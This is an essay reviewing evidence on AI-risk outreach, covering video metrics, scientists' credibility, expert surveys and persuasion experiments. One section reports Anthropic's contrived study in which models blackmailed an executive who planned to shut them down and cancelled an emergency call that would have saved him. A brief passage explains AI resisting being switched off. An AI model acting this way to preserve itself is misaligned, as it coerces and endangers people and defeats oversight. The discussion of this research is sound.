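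Trazzi proposes multiplying views by the number of successful requests for action per view, such as requests to email a representative, and keeping the three quality weights. But views multiplied by actions per view is the total number of actions, which would be easier to count directly. The fidelity weight also becomes partly redundant, since a video that explains the issue badly should already lead to fewer actions. Trazzi concedes that his measure may be short-sighted, because some videos are the first step in a career change that takes years. An email to a representative is also only an attempt to influence policy.

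The team at AI in Context has the best audience data of anyone discussed here, but it says it knows little about who watches its videos or whether they change what anyone does. At the end of 2025 it hadn't settled on a final measure of success. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what to ask of them. The *AI 2027* video ends with a section on what to do and links to several organisations. Counting how many people followed those links, and what they did next, would be an easy place to start.

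80,000 Hours has tried to estimate the value of viewing time. Including staff time, its first video cost $0.11 per hour watched and its second cost $0.39. The team thinks an hour of watching is worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. The equivalent of one reading hour therefore cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.20 and $117 for the second. The team says even the high figures compare well with some of its other programmes, but the top of each range is a hundred times the bottom, which gives donors little guidance.

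Some actions are unwelcome to every campaigner. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, the Inquirer reported that someone using the suspect's name had posted on Substack about MIRI's book. Chris Lehane of OpenAI and others blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The post doesn't show that the book caused the attack, but extreme reactions by one or two people among millions are too rare to appear in an average.

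Audience figures also don't show the reactions that funders hope for most. Suppose ten of the 8.9 million views of the *AI 2027* video each led someone to become a good safety researcher. The video would then have cost $16,000 per researcher, which many funders would consider a bargain even if it had no lasting effect on anyone else. But its 84 million viewer minutes would be the same with or without those ten recruits, and a survey of the audience would probably miss them too. Asking new researchers what brought them into the field would be more practical. Abramovitch did this informally and learned how often Miles's videos had played a part.

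## Whether public outreach costs scientists their credibility

A scientist who warns the public about a catastrophe can lose credibility with fellow scientists, who hand out jobs and honours, with officials, who choose whom to consult, or with the public. Losing it with one group doesn't mean losing it with the others. Morrison (2014) writes in *Carl Sagan*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that Sagan was probably the best-known scientist in the world in the 1980s. NASA twice gave him its medal for distinguished public service. The Academy turned down his nomination for membership in 1992, but two years later gave him its Public Welfare Medal, which honoured his popular work as well as his research.

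The Sagan effect is the supposed loss of standing among fellow scientists that comes with popular fame. People use the name both for the claim that scientists who talk to the public do less or worse research and for the claim that colleagues penalise them however good their research is. Sagan's admirers think that he disproved the first claim but that colleagues penalised him anyway.

### The vote on Carl Sagan

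The National Academy of Sciences keeps its elections secret, but angry members leaked Carl Sagan's rejection to the press. *Kinship With The Stars* (1997), by Jared Diamond, reconstructs the vote from those reports, because Diamond, an Academy member and a popular author himself, had missed the meeting. Sagan came among the top 60 candidates in the postal ballot. The annual meeting usually accepts these candidates without discussion, but someone challenged his election on the floor. A challenged candidate needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and more than a third went against Sagan, so he may have lost despite having majority support. Diamond could recall only one other candidate rejected this way in two decades, during which the Academy elected more than a thousand scientists.

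Many of the opponents cited procedure or said that Sagan's research was too thin, but Diamond suspects that they held his success as a populariser against him. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford agrees in *Popular & Pilloried*, and adds that the Academy's astronomers voted for Sagan while other divisions, notably the particle physicists, voted against him. If that is right, the people best able to judge his research thought it good enough. Benford's account is also hard to reconcile with Diamond's view that astronomy is one of the fields least tolerant of popularisers.

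Sagan's former student Morrison counts more than 300 papers by him, and the biographer Michael Shermer put his output at about one a month. But a member of the Academy could still have voted against him in good faith, because the Academy is supposed to reward important work, which a count of papers doesn't measure. Morrison describes Sagan as an "idea person" who usually left the details to others, and who had less time for research once he took up public causes in the 1980s.

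There was also a political reason to oppose him. Morrison writes that the disputes over nuclear winter made Sagan many enemies, and the vote came a year after his failed forecast about the Kuwait oil fires. If those disputes decided the vote, the usual lesson is slightly wrong, because Sagan would have been rejected for his campaign on existential risk rather than for explaining the planets on television. Nobody can tell from one secret vote how much each mattered. Harvard's refusal to give him tenure, the other standard example, came before he was famous. He moved to Cornell in 1968, five years before his first major popular book and twelve before *Cosmos*. Some of Harvard's astronomers already disliked his outgoing manner and his interests outside ordinary astronomy.

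### Outreach and research output

*Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues, 2008) tested the Sagan effect on a larger scale, at the French national research organisation CNRS. Its scientists list their public talks, interviews and school visits in an annual report. Jensen and colleagues matched the lists for 2004 to 2006 with publication records, which they could do reliably for 3,659 people outside the social sciences and high energy physics. About 41 percent of them had done at least one activity for a general audience in those three years.

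The main measure was the h-index divided by the length of a scientist's career in years. A scientist with an h-index of 20 has written 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times. Scientists who had dealt with the press averaged 0.82, compared with 0.70 for those who had not, and the gap for radio and television was almost the same. Those who had helped at open days averaged 0.68, compared with 0.71 for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In engineering and chemistry, popularisers hardly differed from other scientists.

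Jensen and colleagues also examined whether outreach affected French scientists' promotion. Of 586 candidates for the first senior grade, 179 succeeded. After adjusting for age, sex, field and h-index, candidates who did popular science work had slightly better chances, but the result was borderline and came mainly from the life sciences. For the next grade up, the estimated effect was slightly negative but too uncertain to support a conclusion. The researchers conclude that outreach does not harm French scientists' careers or help them much.

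The study is good evidence against the idea that only failed scientists talk to the public. It can't show that outreach is harmless, because the scientists chose whether to do it. Journalists also tend to call people who are already prominent. Suppose they call only researchers who would otherwise publish four papers a year, and the interviews reduce each researcher's output by half a paper a year. They would still publish 3.5, well above the CNRS average of about 2.3, so media work would be associated with high output even though it reduced the output of everyone who did it. Jensen and colleagues consider this explanation likely, along with others: energetic people may do more of everything, and senior scientists have junior staff who keep the laboratory running while they give talks.

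Scientists' fear of a penalty for outreach can also make the penalty harder to detect. Diamond says that young scientists stay quiet until they have tenure. If so, the scientists most at risk never appear among the popularisers. For *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, AbiGhannam and Dudo interviewed 13 winners and finalists of an American prize for early-career scientists who engage with the public. To cope with disapproval, these scientists produced more research than they otherwise needed to and were selective about which colleagues they told about their outreach. If many popularisers produce extra research for this reason, prejudice against them would make them look unusually productive.

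The French setting also limits how widely the result applies. CNRS researchers hold permanent posts, so they don't face a tenure decision like the one Sagan faced at Harvard. Researchers counted as active if they had made a single school visit in three years, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of fame.

Later work also links outreach to higher academic output but is less reassuring about penalties. AbiGhannam and Dudo cite a 2011 study by Peter Bentley and Svein Kyvik, who found in 13 countries that scientists who write for the public also publish more academic work. They also describe the neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, who published 13 academic papers, several book chapters and 29 popular articles in one year. Her annual review called her output "stellar" but unbalanced. She then questioned other neuroscientists who did prominent public work. Most reported no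 net effect on their careers, but a few described rejected grants or failed nominations for tenure. Yet Martinez-Conde and Macknik conclude in *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, a magazine article from the same period, that the Sagan effect is still a problem. Both can be true if the penalty is rare but severe, which an average would not show. Her inquiry may also have missed some penalties, because everyone she questioned had kept their career and people whose grants fail often don't know why.

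Randomized experiments would give stronger evidence on whether outreach affects scientists' credibility. Trevor Branch and colleagues ran one on individual papers. Eleven scientists with large Twitter followings promoted randomly chosen papers, and three years later those papers had not been cited detectably more than the papers they hadn't promoted. To test the effect of publicity on authors rather than papers, researchers could send hiring committees the same CV with and without a page of television work.

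Colleagues also seem to care how a scientist becomes visible. Simone Rödder found in 2012, as summarised by AbiGhannam and Dudo, that scientists accept a colleague's fame more readily if the colleague has done credible research, holds a prominent post and waits for the media to call. Geoffrey Hinton easily meets the first two conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky holds no university post and seeks publicity, so scientists would be less ready to accept his fame even if he estimated the risk at one percent.

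### How the public judges scientists who take sides

Scientists who warn of existential risk often also call for a policy, and many researchers fear that advocacy makes the public distrust them. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 Americans. Each read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him, which ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy.

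The climate scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups and fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists generally was the same in all six. A call to limit carbon dioxide from power stations was just as specific and didn't reduce his credibility, so specificity wasn't the cause. Perhaps readers disliked nuclear power, or found it an odd thing for a climate scientist to want, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish these explanations. Participants also read only one post by a stranger, whereas a real campaigner repeats a demand for years while opponents respond.

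Scientists lose more credibility when they take sides between political parties. Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, and the following summer Floyd Zhang told a randomly chosen part of a sample of more than 4,000 Americans about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted the journal much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on Covid vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. The endorsement had little effect on Biden's supporters, and Zhang found little evidence that it changed anyone's view of the candidates.

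In a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, which Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published in 2025, 83 percent agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, but only about half wanted them more involved in making policy. Scientists' personal conduct also affects their credibility. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that people gave less credence to a climate researcher's advice when they learned that the researcher used a lot of energy at home or flew often. People may react similarly to someone who warns about AI while working at a company that builds it.

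None of these experiments dealt with extinction. By analogy, a scientist who calls for AI regulation probably risks little credibility with the public as long as the cause stays out of party politics. The effect of calling for a worldwide halt is harder to predict, because people might see it as closer to advocating carbon limits or closer to advocating nuclear power.

### How far AI researchers share the message

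A scientist who issues a warning loses less credibility with colleagues if many of them privately agree with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts reject claims of imminent danger to the species, but cited no survey. The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a small research group that was based at MIRI for years. In 2016 and 2022, it asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences how likely it was that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median answer was 5 percent both times.

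In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts got answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median was again 5 percent and the mean 16 percent, so a minority must have given very high figures. Another group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from a human failure to control advanced AI, and its median was 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because a disaster can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. The groups contained different people, but the gap suggests that respondents didn't have settled estimates.

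About 68 percent of the machine learning researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought good outcomes from AI smarter than people were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer. Writing good papers on machine learning also doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and AI systems have become far more capable since the survey.

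These results are consistent with the Inquirer's sentence, because a researcher can think there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe at some unstated date and still see no scientific support for claims that it is imminent. The surveys rule out the broader statement that experts dismiss existential risk from AI, at least among those who replied. They also don't support presenting near-certainty of catastrophe as the expert view.

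Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests one reason why experts differ in their concern about AI risk. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may make people more concerned, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

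Whether outreach damages scientists' credibility also depends on who counts as an expert. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars from computing, literature, education, ethics and other fields in 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. All of them thought it unhelpful that stories about AI swing between extremes in which it either solves everything or takes over. They blamed the media, science fiction writers and large technology companies, and wanted more stories about ordinary uses. Chubb and colleagues describe this as the view of one professional community, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. Still, university scientists who campaign on extinction risk work alongside colleagues like these, some of whom sit on the committees that award grants.

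### Insiders, donors and officials

For many years, the main risk of talking about AI and extinction was looking foolish. After the 2023 statement, a young researcher could repeat the warning without being the only one to give it. By 2026, prominent advocates of the cause included former AI lab staff, who are hard to dismiss as people who don't understand the technology. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, publicly criticises its safety practices.

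Opponents now question the motives of scientists who warn about AI. Political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, the Inquirer reported. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Scientists at the Cambridge centre or the Future of Life Institute who have no stake in any AI company may still face questions about Tallinn's investment, because he co-founded both organisations.

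Kokotajlo denies that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he sees "a real risk" that many are too cosy with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Insiders have technical authority, but they are also suspected of going easy on their friends. An outsider such as Yudkowsky is less open to that suspicion but has less technical authority.

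Public outreach may damage scientists' credibility with some officials more than with others. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back. She thinks this polarisation also hurts work on civil rights. This is one informed person's impression, and no one seems to have surveyed officials on how much they trust scientists who campaign.

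Such quarrels can last, as Sagan's later career shows. He fought the physicist Edward Teller, a champion of Reagan's missile defences, through much of the 1980s. In 1994 both attended a large meeting in Tucson about the danger of asteroids hitting the Earth. Morrison writes that the organisers hoped for a joint statement, which might have influenced governments because the two men disagreed about so much else. Teller refused to consider it, and they would not even share a platform. Part of the disagreement was about asteroid defence itself, since Sagan opposed plans to develop nuclear weapons for use against asteroids, but their old dispute probably made cooperation harder.

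Any credibility that scientists lose by speaking publicly has to be weighed against the public support they fail to gain by keeping quiet. In *How stupid has science been?*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2025) blames scientists for much of the public's reluctance to defend American science against political attack, partly because the profession has looked down on communicating with the public. This is an opinion piece, and the public may have had other reasons.

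### A video about murder

Campaigners also risk their credibility in how they describe evidence. Drew Spartz says his video reached 10 million views after "murder" replaced "blackmail" in its title. His description of the experiment matches *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's June 2025 study of 16 models from several companies.

In the blackmail test, a model managed email for an invented company. The messages showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models tested threatened to expose him. A separate test put the executive in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. The room sent an automatic call for help, which the model could cancel. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

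The word "murder" has a basis in the paper, since a person who knowingly cancelled an ambulance to save their own job would probably face a charge of that kind. But there was no victim, and the researchers had built the scenario so that the models had few other ways to protect themselves or their goals. Anthropic called the lethal test extremely contrived and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. A viewer who saw only the title could easily think that an AI system had tried to kill a real person.

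A careful title, such as "AI models let a man die in a simulation", would have kept most of the drama. It is unclear whether it would have drawn ten million views, or whether the less careful wording caused them, since a video can become popular for many reasons. Spartz may have corrected the impression in the first minute, but people who scrolled past the title would not have heard the correction.

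Exaggeration probably harms other people more than the person who exaggerates. Spartz gained an audience, but if his viewers later learn that the murder was imaginary, they may discount the next report of a dangerous test, including one from a scientist who described it accurately. Nobody appears to have tracked his viewers to see whether this happens.

### Near-certainty or the range of opinion

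Some readers who share much of MIRI's worry have urged the institute to lead with the range of expert opinion instead of its own near-certainty that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that a probability above 99 percent sounds crazy to newcomers and that the case for it is too long and theoretical for most people to check, so opponents will attack the number and ignore the rest. They also think the institute looks insular when it gives only its own estimate. In their view, it would be alarming enough to say that experts disagree wildly and nobody knows whether the technology is safe.

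MIRI's defenders reply that its leaders are sure, so pleading uncertainty would be dishonest. They add that the institute has never claimed to speak for science as a whole, and that legislators already hear claims about the science from every lobby, so one more might make little impression. They also think the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes less than people suppose. It requires only that companies will build superhuman AI before anyone has managed to make it safe, not that making it safe is especially hard.

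The honesty argument is weaker than it looks, because a speaker can candidly say, "I think this will almost certainly kill us, and most AI researchers put the chance far lower." Critics, however, imply an even split when they say that some experts think 99 percent and others 1 percent, so nobody knows. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half of the researchers gave 5 percent or less on the broad question, so an accurate summary of expert opinion would sound much calmer than the critics want.

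Admitting uncertainty may reduce a speaker's credibility only slightly. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported experiments with more than 5,000 people, including one on the BBC News website, in which some readers saw a statistic with a numerical range around it. They trusted the figure only slightly less than readers who saw the number alone. Vague verbal hedges reduced trust more. The figures covered topics such as unemployment and migration, where a true value exists and statisticians can estimate it, so the result may not apply to estimates of existential risk.

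Several critics of the book objected to its certainty or its dated argument rather than to the idea of risk. Clara Collier, reviewing it in Asterisk magazine, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing. She mainly objected that their conclusions have not changed in response to events. When Yudkowsky developed his argument in the 2000s, he expected programmers to write AI by hand and doubted that neural networks would get far. He has since admitted that mistake. But the book describes neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing and reaches the same conclusion. Collier suggests that human text might give these systems some human values.

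The philosopher William MacAskill, who considers an AI takeover a very serious risk, was also disappointed. He had hoped for a case that took account of recent research and criticism of earlier versions. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker criticized the argument much more harshly, though he accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere and not motivated by money.

Supporters answer that the argument never depended on how people build the machine. They say it would be hard to give the right goals to any system capable enough to do what its makers want, and harder still if engineers train the system without fully understanding it. They add that the book's online supplement addresses the point about human text. These replies may answer Collier's objection on substance, but not her objection about method. If a theory leads to the same near-certain conclusion for two very different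 technologies, readers will want to know what could have changed that conclusion.

Reviews don't measure how much trust a book has won or lost. The book also had admirers, and some of its critics had rejected MIRI's views for years. MacAskill's response matters more for outreach because he already agrees that the danger is grave and would have been a natural ally, but he objected to the strength of the claim. MIRI never expected to convince most recognised AI experts, but it may need people like MacAskill when a legislator asks for a second opinion.

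### Paid partnerships and trust

When a campaign group pays a science presenter, it relies on trust the presenter has built over years. Viewers may extend some of that trust to the message, or they may begin to doubt the presenter. Hank Green's public doubts about extinction could reassure his viewers, or make them wonder why he took ControlAI's money.

Most of the evidence on sponsored content comes from advertising. Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled about sixty papers in 2020 and found that labelling an item as sponsored makes people recognise it as advertising more often, resist it more and find the source less credible. Most of the studies concerned products. A nonprofit with nothing to sell might arouse less suspicion, or more if viewers take it for a political lobby. In a 2017 study of science funding, which is closer to the subject, John Besley and colleagues found that people thought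 worse of a research partnership when it included a company, even if it also included universities or government agencies.

Hidden payments can also expose communicators to accusations that they have been bought. In August 2025, Wired reported that a programme with money from a Democratic-aligned fund was paying online political commentators up to $8,000 a month under contracts that restricted what they could say about the programme. The organisers disputed parts of the account. Other commentators accused the participants of being bought, including some participants who said nobody had told them what to post. A creator on an AI safety fellowship could face the same accusation.

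No published study seems to have measured how paid partnerships on AI risk affect trust in the presenter, the sponsor or scientists in general. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing three groups of regular SciShow viewers the same episode with no label, with the usual short label, or with a sentence naming ControlAI and what it campaigns for. They could then ask each group how much they trust Green on AI and on vaccines, where he has no sponsor and more to lose.

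## Randomised experiments on changing opinion

Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether its article makes people more worried about AI. Comparing readers with non-readers would not show this, because the readers may have been more worried to begin with, like the people in Leiserowitz's surveys who chose to see *The Day After Tomorrow*. In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who reads the article. With a thousand people in each group, the groups will have nearly the same mix of ages, politics, earlier worries and traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group ends up clearly more worried, the article is almost certainly the reason.

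Chance can still produce a gap between the groups. Researchers therefore report a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the message had no effect, and by convention they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. But a team that tests 69 false hypotheses should expect three or four significant results. To guard against this, careful researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. They also raise the p-values to allow for the number of tests.

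Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, but asking for people's views only once, after they read the article, helps because they have no earlier answer to adjust.

The setting is also artificial. Researchers pay people to read something they might otherwise scroll past. If a message raises its readers' concern by a quarter of a point, and one person in twenty reads it in ordinary life, average concern in the population rises by about an eightieth of a point. In most experiments, participants also answer within minutes, without hearing a counterargument. Outside the survey, someone who watches a video on extinction may see a rebuttal the same evening.

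### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested news headlines on 10,800 people in three preregistered studies. They ran the first on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and balanced each sample for ideology and gender. Nobody could take part twice.

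Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential threats from AI. Another group saw five about near-term harms, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and the control group saw none. The headlines were based on real ones, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the topic would differ between groups but the writing style would not.

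Participants then rated existential risks, near-term harms and benefits. In the first study they rated only AI's capability, meaning "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. That wording is ambiguous, since someone can believe that AI could wipe out humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that the question also mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second study they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be), and in the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

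The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.04 before the correction and 0.25 after it, so it could easily be due to chance.

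A five-point scale has four steps and a ten-point scale has nine, so a shift of 0.25 on the shorter scale should correspond to about 0.56 on the longer one. Based on the uncorrected p-value, the true shift on the ten-point scale is probably between zero and 0.6. The two results are therefore compatible, but the effect could also be much smaller than the five-point scale suggests.

Hoes and Gilardi don't give matching estimates of how likely participants thought a catastrophe was within ten years, so the best-supported result comes from the ambiguous question.

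In the third study, people in every group thought that existential risks were less likely than near-term harms and that AI was less capable of causing them. But they rated the two as having about the same impact. This is odd if they took the question literally, because human extinction would matter far more than misinformation or lost jobs. Perhaps people mark anything bad near the top of such a scale, or find it hard to imagine an outcome they don't believe in.

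Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign one, and in the second study they asked about support for AI policies. These outcomes are closer to campaigners' goals than ratings of AI's capability are. But the article only lists them among its 19 outcomes, and the full results of the preregistered tests are in an appendix. The main findings therefore concern belief and don't show whether the headlines increased support for new laws.

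### Whether warnings distract from near-term harms

If warnings of extinction distract the public, the existential headlines should have lowered people's ratings of near-term harms. These are the headlines' effects on those ratings, compared with the control group:

| Measure | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
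| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant after the correction. In the first study, then, warnings about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing ordinary harms too. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

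The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the exception. After reading about extinction, people thought near-term harms would matter less if they happened. The corrected p-value was 0.051, which is too close to the usual threshold to dismiss the result. But the third study, which had more participants, found a small rise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with its result. The second study differed in that half its participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement per category instead of all of them. Either difference might explain the fall, or it might be due to chance.

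The researchers had no obvious wish to defend warnings about extinction. Hoes announced the paper by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but calls the phrase obnoxious. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes fairly narrowly that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

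Separate ratings are also an easy test of whether existential warnings distract from other harms, because a participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas legislators and journalists have limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to study institutions, for example by following what a committee discusses before and after a prominent warning.

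### Fear, hope and a single victim

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna tested whether the tone of a warning matters, and she posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful article focused only on the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

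The fearful article raised people's rating of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of the fearful article's readers gave the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest. They were also the most willing to support a six-month pause on some AI development. But they found their article less credible than readers of the other articles found theirs.

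The pattern was different for regulation. Johanna asked about a federal agency that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Readers of all three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest on average among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough that they could be due to chance. Despite this, an automatic summary below her post states that the hopeful appeal creates greater support for regulation.

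Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well because its readers believed that regulation would work. That fits research on fear appeals, which finds that frightening messages are more persuasive when they also offer something useful to do. But she randomised only the articles, not the beliefs or emotions that followed. People who trust government may both expect regulation to work and support it whatever they have just read, so a link between expectation and support doesn't show that one caused the other. The same problem affects her finding that fear drives support for a pause.

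Johanna used only one article for each tone, so the differences in effect could come from something other than tone, such as a clumsy paragraph or a good example. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right analysis. The finding that all three articles raised support for regulation is more reliable than any ranking of them, because it doesn't depend on why one article had a larger effect than another.

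A blunt warning increased support for a pause, the closest of these measures to what MIRI wants, but it also lost some credibility. A single survey can't show whether that loss would grow if the same people heard the warning every week.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward and colleagues ran for her honours thesis. They wrote two versions of several short stories about AI risks, including deepfakes, biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. One version followed an individual victim and the other gave figures for the scale of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story, and the researchers measured their concern before and after.

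Concern rose after every story, but more after those about an individual. The general rise could partly be a demand effect, because every participant read about a risk and answered the same questions twice. The difference between versions is harder to explain that way, since readers of both could guess the study's purpose equally well.

Existential risk has no victims yet, so a campaigner would have to invent one. The most compelling of Ward's stories was invented, and followed someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed, so readers apparently didn't need a real case. A story about a machine that escapes human control may not work as well, because a nerve agent is a familiar kind of weapon and Ward's story is about one person rather than the whole species.

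### Written arguments and their rebuttals

In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander reports an early test on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. More than 3,000 of them each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their date of birth. This is nearly as good as random assignment, since that digit is unrelated to people's worries about AI. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo.

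Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Readers of the four AI essays ended up more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the AI essays didn't differ reliably from one another. To limit demand effects, Alexander asked only half the participants for their views beforehand, and the two halves gave similar results. A commenter pointed out that people might still have been polite to a writer they liked. The sample was also unusual, because only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate and 70 percent said they had finished a long essay.

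AI Impacts, the research group behind the large surveys of AI experts, later tested much shorter arguments on ordinary Americans and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Around 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again.

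In the first results, people often said that they found an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate, which puzzled the researchers. Each argument had counterarguments printed below it. Of the 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1 time in 80.

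When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average estimate in the main round rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. This is weak evidence of persuasion, because if 175 people were each equally likely to raise or lower their estimate, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would occur about 7 percent of the time.

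The comparison with and without counterarguments also wasn't randomised. AI Impacts changed the survey between rounds, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because in 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed that two opposing messages of similar strength tend to cancel out, while either one alone moves opinion. Most tests of warnings about AI present only one side, so they probably overstate the effect the same warning would have in a public argument.

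AI Impacts also included a placebo, which told some people "here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity" but then explained only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The placebo was the third worst at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling argument. Such ratings are evidently a poor guide to whether an argument changes a belief, which matters for message tests that rely on them.

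The argument from expert opinion did worst. It cited experts who gave, for example, a 5 percent chance of human extinction. Before reading anything, participants had given a median estimate of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent, so one reader of the post suggested that the lower expert figure had pulled their estimates down. If so, leading with the range of expert opinion, as some of MIRI's critics want, could leave the public less worried than before. The arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand did best. With only about 45 people per argument, though, the order could easily change in a second test.

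People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from ranges shown on buttons, two of which covered everything below 5 percent, than when they used a slider or typed a number. Poll results on how likely the public thinks extinction is therefore depend partly on the answer format.

### Who delivers the message

The experiments so far varied the message and mostly identified the messenger only vaguely. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied both, with 2,142 American participants. Its subject was AI's effect on the environment rather than existential risk.

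Participants read a short text that either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using as much electricity as whole countries. Half the readers of each text learned that it came from a scientist, and the other half that it came from a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

The control group's average was 8.5. The favourable text raised it by 20.7 points when it came from the news and 20.4 when it came from a scientist. The critical text lowered it by 30.4 points from the news and 28.4 from a scientist. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, but the messenger made a clear difference to only one, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. Chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons.

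The messengers differed only slightly, because the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Readers in both groups could reasonably think the claim rested on research. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect the same result if the messenger were a celebrity, a campaigner without a university post or the head of an AI company.

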